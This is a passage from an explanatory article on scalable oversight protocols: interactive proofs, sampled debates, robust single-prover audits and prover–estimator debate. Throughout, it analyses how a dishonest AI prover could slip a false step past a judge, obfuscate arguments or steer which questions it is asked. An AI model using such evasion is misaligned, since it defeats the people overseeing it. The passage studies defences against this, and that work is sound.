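Any line the prover sends in the first round differs from the true line, because the two have different totals. Two different lines cross at most once, so the random draw turns the prover's false claim into a true one with probability at most 1/101. The same holds in each later round. The judge therefore catches the prover at least 90 per cent of the time while evaluating *e* at only one point, whereas checking one random step would catch it 1 time in 1,024.

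A larger field makes a cheating prover less likely to escape detection. With 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁷. The field also needs more elements than there are steps, because a count of 101 errors would equal 0 in a field of 101 elements.

The judge draws each random number only after the prover has sent the preceding line. Nobody has to know which step is wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives the prover no advantage. Suppose a prover claims that no number in a certain interval divides RSA-2048, but the interval contains a factor. An exact formula can test divisibility, so the judge would almost certainly catch the prover, even though nobody knows the factor. However, an honest prover with a true claim of this kind would have to add up values for as many as 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers.

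Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a version for computations that a prover can feasibly run, in which the honest prover does only polynomially more work than the computation itself requires. According to Chen and colleagues, the judge's work grows with the length of the input and the depth of the computation, meaning its longest chain of dependent operations. The judge can therefore check a million operations arranged in 20 layers with little work. The method saves the judge much less work on a chain of 1,024 steps that each start from the previous result, unless the steps themselves are large.

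In 1990, complexity theorists extended the method from sums to formulas that alternate "there is" and "for every". This proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches with two provers.

### A code that the judge prescribes

In the example above, the judge could evaluate *e* without help. But usually, whether a step is right depends on intermediate results that only the prover has. In a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the prover therefore writes those results in a highly redundant code, and the judge reads a few bits at random positions.

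Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues describe a code of this kind in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). One ingredient turns a string of ten bits into 1,024 bits, one for each subset of the ten. Each new bit records whether its subset contains an odd number of ones. Changing one original bit changes exactly 512 of the 1,024.

This code would be far too long for a whole proof, since 100 bits would become 2¹⁰⁰ bits. Condon and colleagues first represent the long string as a table of values of a low-degree polynomial, then apply the parity code to each value. The result is only polynomially longer than the original, and two different strings still produce encodings that differ in many places.

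The judge's random checks test whether the prover's text is close to a valid codeword and whether the string it encodes obeys the rules of a correct proof. A false claim fails a constant fraction of these checks, however long the proof is. For any claim in NP, the judge can accept every correct proof and reject a false claim at least half the time by reading only a constant number of bits. Sixteen bits are almost enough, with a proof whose length grows slightly faster than the cube of the original proof's length.

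The prover can choose which intermediate results to state, but the judge prescribes the layout, the length and the set of possible checks, so the prover can't dilute an error by padding the argument. The prover must also write its text in an error-correcting code, which spreads any error across the text, and a text that ignores the code fails the first test.

### Debates that the judge only samples

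Condon and colleagues applied the same idea to debates. They describe a voter who is too busy to follow a debate between two candidates but can tell with near certainty who won from a few randomly chosen sound bites, provided the candidates use the right format.

In this format, the players debate as usual but write their moves in the prescribed code. At the end, the player arguing for "yes" adds a PCP to show that a judge who had read everything would have ruled for "yes", or that the other player encoded a move badly. The judge then samples a constant number of bits. If the right answer is "yes", a player who argues well for it always wins. If the right answer is "no" and the player arguing for it is capable, the judge wrongly rules for "yes" at most half the time, and repeated sampling lowers this error rate.

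A judge who reads only a constant number of bits can check NP claims without an opponent for the prover, and PSPACE claims with one. The encoding that makes this possible also makes the debate much longer, but Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* reduces the added length. If a circuit of size *s* defines the original debate, the encoded version has length close to *s*, up to logarithmic factors, and the judge still reads only a constant number of bits.

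This seems to conflict with the finding of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs about log *n* queries and that randomness hardly helps. But Condon and colleagues let the judge read the whole question and count only the bits it reads from the debate, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues count what it reads from both.

The random sampling saves reading, but it doesn't help an opponent who can't tell which subclaim is false.

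### Why the last question has no human answer

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the judge has to evaluate *e* at ten random numbers, beginning with 57 and 20. If each step is a logical formula, this is easy. The judge replaces "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*. These expressions agree with logic when every input is 0 or 1, and they also give a value for every other input. (A formula that uses a variable several times produces a higher degree, so it needs a larger field.)

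If every step is instead a question for a person, such as whether a particular study of caffeine has a clear methodological flaw, the judge can ask about step 700 or step 701. But it can't ask about a step whose digits are 57, 20 and eight other random numbers, because no study corresponds to that step.

The judge could calculate the missing value from the answers to real questions, but would typically need all 1,024 of them. The simplest extension is a weighted sum of those answers, and at a typical random point none of the weights is zero. Having people check every step would take the same number of answers.

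These protocols represent human judgement as a black box of the kind complexity theorists call an oracle. All the parties can query it, but none of them can write it as a formula and substitute 57 for a digit.

### Results that survive a black box

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties have access to an arbitrary oracle. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argues that an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because these protocols treat people as oracles. If a theorem's proof relies on the inner workings of every step, the theorem gives no assurance about a protocol in which some steps are human judgements.

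Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, tested several classic results this way using a random oracle, which decides each answer by an independent coin toss. The table gives their findings, followed by the corresponding results for multi-prover proofs and cross-examination. "Holds" means that the protocol still decides every problem in the class when its computations may also consult the oracle.

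| Protocol | Class without an oracle | With a random oracle |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, questioned at random | PSPACE | Fails |
| Debate, opponent speaks at random | PSPACE | Fails |
| Debate, judge reads everything | PSPACE | Holds |
| Debate, judge samples a few bits | PSPACE | Fails |
| Several provers who can't communicate | NEXP | Fails |
| Debate with cross-examination of saved copies | NEXP | Holds |

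With an oracle, the single-prover result fails on claims that something does not exist. Suppose the oracle marks some strings of *n* bits, and a prover wants to show that it has marked none. The oracle's answer about one string gives no information about the others, so the judge has no polynomial to test and can only ask about the 2ⁿ strings one at a time. In a debate, an opponent names a marked string if there is one, and the judge checks it with a single question to the oracle. This works with any oracle, because the proof that debate reaches PSPACE does not depend on the internal steps of the judge's calculations.

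Russell and Sundaram show that debate against an opponent who speaks at random has exactly the power of a single-prover proof, relative to any oracle. Without an oracle, both have the power of PSPACE, because algebra makes random questions as useful as well-chosen ones. With a random oracle, both are weaker than debate against a competent opponent.

The sampled debates fail for a different reason, which is that the judge reads too few bits for the prover to convey which string the oracle has marked, even if the prover knows it. Suppose the marked string is 100 bits long and the judge reads only ten bits of the debate. Those ten bits can have 1,024 different values. If the judge then asks the oracle ten questions, it can reach at most 10,240 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings for any given outcome of its coin tosses. Russell and Sundaram's proof makes the marked string longer than the number of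 bits the judge may read, whatever fixed power of *n* that is.

This failure seems less serious for AI oversight than the single-prover failure. It depends on questions too long for the judge to read, and a person ruling on one step of an argument will normally read the question. The single-prover failure doesn't depend on length, and it affects the kind of claim an auditor most wants to check, that an argument contains no errors.

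A theorem that fails to relativise is still true. In 1981, Bennett and Gill suggested that natural complexity classes would relate to each other in the same way with a random oracle as without one. This implied that single-prover proofs were weaker than PSPACE, but the 1990 theorem showed that they are not. For most questions in complexity theory, the oracle is an artificial addition, so a proof that avoids it is an achievement. In scalable oversight, however, the black box is human judgement, which is part of the problem itself.

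Relativising is also not enough to make a protocol safe. The theorem about debate relativises, yet obfuscated arguments still defeat debaters with limited computing power. A single oracle represents the limits of what anyone knows about human judgement, but not of what the AI systems can work out.

### One prover and 1,024 human answers

The single-prover failure in the table concerns searches through exponentially many strings, which a real prover couldn't carry out anyway. A later result also rules out efficient checking for computations the prover can easily complete. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof relativises for all computations, as Chen and colleagues report. The intuition is that a computation may query a random oracle many times and depend on every answer being right. The judge then has to check every answer itself, so the proof saves it no work.

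The running example shows why more rounds or cleverer questions wouldn't help. Its conclusion holds only if people would approve all 1,024 steps, and the judge can ask people about only 100 of them. Suppose first that the prover is honest and people would approve every step. The judge then hears "yes" to all 100 questions and accepts, as completeness requires.

If one human answer, chosen at random, is changed from "yes" to "no", the conclusion becomes false, but a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. The judge can notice the change only if that answer is among the 100 it asks about, which happens with probability at most 100/1,024. It therefore accepts the false conclusion at least 90 per cent of the time. To reduce that rate to one third, it would have to ask about at least 683 steps.

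The argument holds for any number of rounds and any code. Cryptography doesn't help, because the dishonest prover only has to do the honest prover's work. The argument also holds if the judge chooses its 100 questions after hearing everything the prover has to say, because the honest messages contain no hint about which answer will change.

The example holds even though people are more predictable than a random oracle. It requires only that people could approve 1,023 steps and reject one, with nothing in the other answers to reveal which. A flawed study among a thousand sound ones is such a case.

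An opponent avoids this problem because its messages depend on the changed answer. If it can predict human judgement, it names the step that a human would reject, and the judge needs to ask only one question. Chen and colleagues find two ways to use a single prover instead. The first is to consider only conclusions that would still hold if a small fraction of the answers were wrong, which excludes the example. The second is to assume that the black box has algebraic structure.

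### Black boxes with structure

Chen and colleagues' second approach assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the parties can query at any point in the field. The judge then needs only one answer from the oracle, even if the conclusion depends on all of its answers.

In the running example, the prover would encode its 1,024 questions as numbers and find a polynomial *G* such that *G*(1) is the first question, *G*(2) the second, and so on. A second polynomial, *F*, gives the answers. The prover commits to both and proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that these answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then draws a random number *u*, has the prover reveal *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*).

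If even one of the prover's answers is wrong, *F* differs from the polynomial of correct answers. With an oracle of degree 100, both polynomials have degree at most 102,400, so they agree at no more than 102,400 points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the judge is practically certain to pick a point where they differ. To construct *F*, the honest prover has to consult the oracle up to 102,400 times instead of 1,024. The guarantee holds only against provers that run in polynomial time and can't break the commitment.

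Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle could represent a database such as the web, because a standard method turns any table of zeros and ones into a low-degree polynomial. Someone the judge trusts would still have to supply the polynomial's values at points that match no entry in the table. Human judgement faces the same obstacle here as in the sum-check protocol. The number *G*(*u*) almost never encodes a question a person could read, and building the polynomial from human answers would require an answer to every possible question. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

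Cryptographers face a similar obstacle when proving statements about a computation that calls a random oracle. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, note that applications replace the oracle with a concrete function and use that function's inner workings. This replacement is a heuristic because the security proof covers only the ideal oracle.

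A developer could do the same with human judgement by training a model to predict it. Irving and colleagues propose using such predictors to save human time in debates, while people judge a sample of the same debates to measure how often the model agrees with them. A trained model is a long but explicit calculation, so a prover could in principle use the algebraic methods to show that the model approved all 1,024 steps. The proof would establish only what the model decided, so if the model wrongly approved step 700, the proof would still be valid but the conclusion could be false.

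## Random checks that suffice when the conclusion tolerates errors

If 52 of 1,024 answers are false, a random audit of 40 answers finds at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. A single false answer is much more likely to be missed. The judge therefore does not need an opponent when the conclusion can be wrong only if at least 52 of the answers behind it are wrong. Chen and colleagues base three single-prover protocols on this idea.

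### Conclusions that survive wrong answers

Suppose the question is whether most of 1,024 studies support the use of a drug, and only people can judge whether a given study does. If people would say yes for 600 studies, 88 of those answers would have to change to eliminate the majority. If they would say yes for 513, one change would be enough.

A conclusion is ε-robust if it stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers change. This must hold whichever answers change, because a dishonest prover will pick the most damaging ones. With ε = 5 per cent, the conclusion must stay the same under any 51 changes. The drug review meets this standard if people would say yes to at least 564 studies or to at most 461. The running example, a chain of 1,024 steps, does not meet it, because one false step defeats its conclusion.

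The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the prover first answers whether each of 512 studies is sound, then answers 512 follow-up questions, two about each of the first 256 studies that pass. If it wrongly rejects the first study, every later study that passes moves up one place in the order. Nearly all the follow-up questions then change, although the prover has given only one wrong answer.

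Chen and colleagues therefore count only the wrong answers themselves. They imagine an adversary who replaces some answers to the first group of questions. The altered answers determine the next group of questions, people answer those truthfully, and the adversary again replaces some answers. The computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever the adversary replaces at most a fraction ε of all the answers.

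Their definition requires this for every input. A general procedure for reviewing drugs would not meet it, because the studies of at least one drug will split almost evenly. Guan and colleagues' definition applies to one input at a time, so the procedure can be robust for one drug and not for another.

### Committing to every answer

The simplest protocol uses a hash tree, which lets a prover commit to a long list and later reveal single entries. For the drug review with ε = 5 per cent, it works as follows:

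1. The prover works through the whole procedure and records all 1,024 questions and answers. It computes a short fingerprint of each question–answer pair, then a fingerprint of each two neighbouring fingerprints, and so on for ten rounds until one is left. It sends this last fingerprint, the root, to the judge.
2. The prover proves that it knows a list that matches the root and leads to the claimed output. Each question on the list has to be the one that the procedure asks, given the answers before it.
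3. The judge draws 2/ε random positions, which makes 40. For each one, the prover reveals the question, the answer and the ten fingerprints that connect them to the root.
4. The judge checks the fingerprints and puts the 40 questions to people. It accepts if every answer matches.

The proof in the second step involves no human judgement, because the committed answers replace it. The rest is an ordinary calculation that the judge can check by existing methods. Chen and colleagues use a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992.

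The prover has to show that it knows a list matching the root. A proof that such a list exists would be worthless. The root is much shorter than the list, so many other lists have the same root, including some that would lead to a false output, though nobody can feasibly find them.

### Why the unchecked answers don't matter

The 40 checks leave at least 984 answers unexamined, and some of these may be wrong. Suppose the prover claims that most studies support the drug, but people would say yes to only 461. The prover's list needs at least 513 yeses to pass the second step, so at least 52 of its answers are wrong, though the prover can choose which ones. All 40 checks miss them about 12 per cent of the time. Three runs with fresh draws reduce this to 0.2 per cent and require 120 human answers in total.

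The judge learns only that probably no more than 51 answers are wrong, but the conclusion holds even with that many errors. As in the sum-check protocol, obfuscation doesn't help the prover. To limit the chance of false acceptance to one third, the judge needs 22 human answers. If one wrong answer could reverse the conclusion, the judge would need at least 683.

Soundness depends on robustness, but completeness doesn't, since an honest prover with a correct answer always passes. If people would say yes to exactly 512 studies, a dishonest prover needs only one wrong answer to claim a majority, and 40 checks miss that answer 96 per cent of the time.

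### Soundness without a hash function

The hash-tree protocol is only computationally sound. A prover with enough computing power could find two lists with the same root, wait until the judge has drawn which entries to check, and reveal those entries from whichever list suited it. Chen and colleagues also give two statistically sound protocols.

If all the questions are fixed in advance, the prover doesn't need to commit to anything, because the input and people's judgements already determine the correct list of answers. The judge uses an interactive proof of proximity, which lets them read only a few entries of a long list and still reject it if it differs from every acceptable list in at least a chosen fraction of entries. When the prover's claim is false, robustness ensures that the correct list differs by at least that fraction from any list that would support the claim.

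A proof of proximity assumes that the judge can look up entries reliably, but here only the prover has the list. The judge therefore asks the prover for the question at each position it wants to check, and puts those questions to people. The prover must also prove that these are the right questions for those positions. This proof involves no human judgement when the questions depend only on the input.

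This last step causes trouble when questions depend on earlier answers. In the example with follow-up questions, the 700th question depends on which of the 512 studies passed. The judge can't check all 512 answers, so it asks for a second proof of proximity. But that proof shows only that the question follows from some list close to the true one. If ten false rejections still count as close, the prover can make the 700th question about any of 11 studies. It can choose the study after seeing which positions the judge wants, so it controls what it is asked, even if all its answers to those questions are true.

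To fix this, the prover sends a checksum of each list of questions and answers at the start. The checksum comes from an error-correcting code, and two different lists that are both close to the true one never share a checksum. In each later proof, the prover must show that its list is close to the true one and matches the checksum. At most one list does both, so the prover can no longer choose between lists.

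A simple total wouldn't work as a checksum, because two changes could cancel out. A standard code that allows for 51 changes needs a checksum of 102 symbols. Unlike a fingerprint, this checksum is secure against unlimited computing power, but it gets longer as the number of tolerated errors grows.

Both protocols save human answers but may save little computing. Ignoring smaller terms, the judge's running time grows with the product of ε, the number of questions and the depth of the computation. With ε = 5 per cent and a depth of 20, that product equals the number of questions. A conclusion that holds despite 51 wrong answers also holds despite ten, so the judge can lower ε to 1 per cent, which requires more human answers but less computing.

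### Restoring the prover's state

Guan and colleagues replace the hash tree with rewinding. The judge saves the prover's state once the prover has fixed its list, then restores that state before asking for each entry, so no answer can depend on the other questions, as with the saved copies in cross-examination. The protocol is statistically sound against any prover the judge can fully rewind, but a prover that can store information outside the saved state could cheat.

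The judge reads the description of the procedure once, and after that its running time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. Avoiding cryptography may also be prudent when the prover is a powerful AI system. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would imply a much faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

One test of the protocol used a small image classifier that identifies a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, with about 59 per cent accuracy. The computation takes a majority vote of the classifier's outputs across 256 to 67 million six-pixel views of one image. At every size, the judge needed a median of 74 to 80 outputs from the classifier to keep the chance of false acceptance below one in a trillion. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly.

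The researchers had selected images whose votes were unusually robust, typically tolerating about 30 per cent wrong answers. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, reaching the same certainty would take 555 checks, more than half of the 1,024 answers in the drug review.

Guan and colleagues also note that the judge could have estimated these votes without a prover by sampling about as many views. The prover helps more when the margin is small. Estimating the drug review directly, with the same 12 per cent risk of error, would take more than 100 human answers instead of 40, because the sample has to distinguish 45 per cent from 55. Sampling alone doesn't work for procedures that choose later questions based on earlier answers.

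### An oracle that needs only one question

The low-degree protocol from the previous section needs only one oracle answer and doesn't require the conclusion to tolerate errors, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial.

Human judgement is unlikely to fit this description. Chen and colleagues encode each question as a single number. A non-constant polynomial of degree 100 takes each of the values 0 and 1 at no more than 100 points, so it can answer at most 200 yes–no questions. Using a separate variable for each bit of the question removes this limit, but people still can't answer at the judge's random points.

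The table compares the protocols. In it, *d* is the number of groups of questions, where each group after the first depends on earlier ones, and the chance of false acceptance is at most 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Requires | Soundness | Oracle answers the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity | ε-robust conclusion, questions fixed in advance | Statistical | Proportional to σ/ε |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums | ε-robust conclusion | Statistical | About σ*d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors |
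| Hash tree | ε-robust conclusion | Computational | 2/ε for each run |
| Rewinding | ε-robust conclusion, prover the judge can rewind | Statistical | Proportional to σ/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | Oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | 1 |

### Who writes the procedure

In all these protocols, the judge starts with a description of the whole procedure, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and lacks only the time to carry it out. The prover therefore doesn't choose the decomposition. Chen and colleagues leave open how to supervise a task when the judge has no such description, as is often the case when an AI system knows more than its supervisors.

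A developer could try to get around this with a general procedure that asks people whether each step of any argument the prover writes is valid, and accepts the argument if they say every step is. That procedure is fixed in advance, but a single answer can reverse its result. Accepting arguments in which 90 per cent of the steps are valid would usually make the result robust, but acceptance would no longer establish the prover's conclusion, which may depend on an invalid step.

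### Knowing that a conclusion is robust

The judge also has to know that the conclusion is robust, and the protocol doesn't test this. For a simple count, the prover can show robustness by proving a stronger claim. If the prover's list contains at least 564 yeses and the audit shows that probably no more than 51 answers are wrong, people would say yes to at least 513 studies, so the majority holds despite the errors.

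More complicated procedures have no such shortcut. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 answers out of 1,024, so nobody can try them all. Chen and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Asking several people

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could change would not mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

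But asking several people does not make a chain of steps robust. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,024 steps and all five reject one of them. The prover can get that step accepted by misreporting just three answers. The procedure therefore tolerates only two wrong answers out of 5,120, so the formula 2/ε gives 5,120 checks. Asking more people about each step doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows about as fast as the number of wrong answers tolerated.

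Separate arguments for the same conclusion work better. Suppose the procedure examines 32 arguments of 32 steps each and accepts the conclusion if at least 17 of them hold. If every argument contains a false step, the prover has to misreport at least 17 answers to get the conclusion accepted. The procedure therefore tolerates 16 wrong answers out of 1,024, and 128 checks are enough. This requires many independent arguments, which Barnes hoped honest debaters would usually have.

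Redundancy is better suited to correcting people's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorems don't allow for such mistakes. If people can be wrong, their mistakes use up part of the tolerance. Suppose they misjudge 30 of the 1,024 studies in the prover's favour. A prover that needs 52 wrong answers can include those 30 without risk, since people will confirm them. Only the other 22 can fail a check, so the chance that 40 checks find one of them falls from 88 to 58 per cent.

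A majority vote reduces these mistakes if people make them independently. If each of five people misjudges 10 per cent of the studies, the majority misjudges only nine of the 1,024. But if the same 10 per cent of studies mislead nearly everyone, the majority misjudges 102, twice as many as the conclusion tolerates, and asking more people won't help. Some questions do mislead many people in the same way, and the physics problems in the OpenAI debates were meant to do this.

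A robust conclusion can still hold when people err on a random subset of questions, or on an arbitrary subset of limited size, as long as their errors and the prover's lies together stay within its tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave both cases as open problems for debate. It is hard to guarantee that the errors will be few when the prover writes the text that people judge, such as a contract, because a passage worded to mislead one reader will probably mislead the others too.

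## Prover–estimator debate: pricing the subclaims instead of attacking one

A random audit will probably miss a single false step, and an opponent who can't locate it has to guess which subclaim to attack. In prover–estimator debate, the opponent is instead an estimator that states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side knows where the error is, the estimator can spread its doubt across all the subclaims, and the prover can't tell which probability to challenge.

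Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the protocol in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### How a debate runs

The rewards depend on a number ρ, which limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the claim they support. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε. For example, ρ is 2 for a claim that needs both of its subclaims to be true, and 4 for one that needs all four.

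At the start, the prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the result matches the prover's answer, the prover receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the tree. Each round then works as follows:

1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
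2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Four subclaims have 16 combinations.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and an agreed rule determines whether the claim would be true in that case.
5. The prover wins or loses its bet.
6. The prover selects a subclaim, which becomes the current claim and keeps the probability the estimator gave it.

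The bet pays the prover *s*(*z* − *p*)/ρᵏ and the estimator the negative of that amount. Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the claim, *z* is 1 if the draw makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is the number of levels between the claim and the leaves. The value of *s* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".

These bets test whether the estimator's probabilities agree with one another. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but its distribution over the subclaims implies only 60 per cent. A bet of "too high" then gains 0.3/ρᵏ on average. Human judgement is needed only at the leaf, where the judge's answer replaces the random draw and the bet gains the full *s*(*z* − *p*).

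Before this final check, the prover must state what the step contains without seeing the rest of the debate. Its statements about the leaves therefore come from one consistent argument, for the same reason that separated copies answer from a fixed table. The rule doesn't cover the wording of the subclaims higher up.

### One false subclaim among four

Suppose a conclusion holds only if four checkable subclaims are all true. Both sides know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The tree has depth 1 and ρ is 4, so the opening reward is 1/16, and the stake is 1/4 for the bet on the conclusion and 1 for the bet at the leaf.

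The prover claims the conclusion is true. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero, so the prover gets no opening reward. The estimator then gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations with exactly one false subclaim. The conclusion is false in all four, as the estimator predicted, so the bet on the conclusion yields no reward.

Each subclaim now has a 3/4 chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets "too low", it gains 1/4 with probability 3/4 and loses 3/4 with probability 1/4, so on average it gains nothing. Betting "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. The prover would have gained 1/16 if it had admitted at the start that the conclusion was false.

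If all four subclaims are true, the estimator loses by giving the same estimates, because the prover can bet "too low" on any subclaim and gain 1/4 for certain. The estimator would have lost only 1/16 by accepting the conclusion, so it has no incentive to report more doubt than it has.

The example also shows why the estimator needs a joint distribution. If it could only give each subclaim an independent 3/4 chance, all four would be true in about 32 per cent of draws. The prover could then bet that a probability of zero was too low for the conclusion and gain about 0.08 on average, more than the 1/16 for an honest answer.

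### Why the stakes grow towards the leaves

An estimator can hide a large error by spreading it across the subclaims. In the example, rejecting a true conclusion is an error of 1, but the error on each subclaim is only 1/4. If every bet had the same stake, the estimator could deny the prover its opening reward and lose little later.

If the estimator's probabilities are consistent, the definition of ρ implies that an error of size *e* on a claim requires an error of at least *e*/ρ on one of the subclaims. The stake grows by a factor of ρ at each level, so the estimator loses just as much on the smaller error. If it switches to accurate probabilities partway down, they contradict its earlier ones, and the prover wins the bet on that inconsistency. A prover that can recognise the worst estimate at every split therefore always wins back more than it lost at the start.

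In the running example, each claim depends on both its children, so ρ is 2. The opening reward is 1/2,048. The first bet has a stake of 1/1,024, and the stake doubles until it reaches 1 at the judge's check. Suppose one of the 1,024 steps is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero, each half of the argument 1/2, each quarter 3/4, and so on down to 1,023/1,024 for a single step. The prover's bets then have an average value of zero at every level.

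But an honest answer earns only 1/2,048, while a prover that bets in every round can win or lose far more in a single debate. The standard error of the prover's average reward would shrink to 1/2,048 only after about 8,000 such debates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρᵈ. If the opponent instead picked subclaims at random, the number would grow with *q*ᵈ. In the running example, ρ and *q* are both 2, so the protocol has no advantage over random selection on this measure.

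### The soundness theorem

The theorem concerns the prover's average reward over a distribution of questions. For any strategy the prover may adopt and any small number η, there is an estimator strategy of limited size that keeps this average below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

An honest prover that has stable arguments, and can identify which of their subclaims are true, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ per question. A prover that answers one question in five wrongly can earn at most about 80 per cent of that. This upper bound holds even if the prover obfuscates by splitting easy questions into subclaims that neither side can settle.

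The proof relies on probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this using all tests within a certain computing budget. Each test takes a question with its subclaims, a combination of true and false answers, and the estimator's distribution, and returns a score between −1 and 1. The estimator's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth if every test's average score changes by at most δ when the combinations come from the correct answers instead of the estimator's distribution.

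In the four-subclaim example, one test might be whether the third subclaim is false. Over many questions of this kind, it is false about a quarter of the time, both in fact and in draws from the estimator's distribution. The estimator can pass this test without knowing the answer to any particular question.

The prover's bets count as tests, so replacing the random draws with the correct answers would change the average payment in each round by less than δ. Each bet would then compare the true answer for the current claim with the probability the estimator gave it one round earlier. That probability was also indistinguishable from the truth, so the prover gains less than about 2δ per round. Setting δ to η/(2*d* + 1) keeps its total gain from bets within η.

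It remains to show that such an estimator exists and isn't too large. The proof constructs one by online gradient descent, a method that improves a prediction through a series of small corrections:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all combinations.
2. Look for a test whose average score differs by at least δ between the estimator's distribution and the correct answers.
3. Shift the probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they still add up to 1.
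4. Repeat until no test finds a difference that large.

Suppose the estimator gives every subclaim a 75 per cent chance, but the prover has noticed that subclaims about dates are true 90 per cent of the time. The prover can profit by betting that the estimates for those subclaims are too low. This betting rule is a test that the current distribution fails, so the next correction raises the probabilities of subclaims about dates. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to 9 × 2^*q*/δ², which is 7,200 for three subclaims and δ = 0.1.

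### What the estimator's strategy costs

The estimator's strategy is a circuit that can run the prover's strategy at each of its gates. The circuit has size O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because *q* subclaims have 2^*q* combinations. The number of corrections grows with 2^*q*, each correction covers 2^*q* probabilities, and the estimator must output a distribution with 2^*q* entries.

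The factor *q* · 2^(3*q*) is 1,536 for three subclaims, about 10.7 billion for ten, and around 10⁹¹ for a claim that rests directly on 99 published papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *q* to stay fixed as questions get longer.

The bound also depends on η, which has to be small compared with the reward for an honest answer. In the running example, keeping η to 1 per cent of 1/2,048 gives a circuit size of about 5 × 10¹⁴ times *n*, up to an unspecified constant. An estimator could read all 1,024 steps with far less computation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving for a tree of this size. The figure is an upper limit for the worst prover, though. Against a prover that hides one false step at random, the estimator needs only the simple series of probabilities from 0 to 1,023/1,024.

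For larger trees, η has to shrink along with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so the bound grows roughly as ρ²ᵈ, while the number of leaves grows as *q*ᵈ. The bound can therefore improve on a full search only if ρ is less than the square root of *q*, and even then only in very deep trees.

### A prover that leads and an estimator that follows

The theorem fixes the prover's strategy first because the proof constructs the estimator to match a particular prover. The stable outcome of a game with this order is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best given that the other player will respond as well as it can. In this protocol the prover leads. An honest prover can safely commit first because it does well against every estimator.

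Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the soundness bound to limit the prover's errors at equilibrium. Suppose the prover answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly. A good estimator can keep the prover's average reward to at most (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The prover could earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ by switching to honest answers, if it has stable arguments it can defend for all but a tiny share of questions. If η is at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and each player is within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of its best possible reward, γ must be less than 5ε, since a higher error rate would make switching worthwhile.

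With ε = 1 per cent, the prover gets fewer than 5 per cent of questions wrong. But in the running example, both players would have to come within about five millionths of their best possible rewards, in a game where a single bet at the leaf can win or lose almost 1.

The theorem doesn't prove that training can reach such an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their gradient descent "cannot be run", because every correction requires the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, asked whether proving that a small estimator exists might be too weak a result to matter in practice. Training would have to find the estimator by rewarding it in actual debates, and nobody has proved that this works.

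Because of the order of play, the researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against a well-adapted opponent. An estimator that has learned to expect one false subclaim in four will give each subclaim a 3/4 chance of being true. If the prover starts writing arguments with two false subclaims in four, it can bet "too high" on a random one and gain 1/4 on average until the estimator adjusts. With too few estimator updates, training would reward the prover for adding false subclaims.

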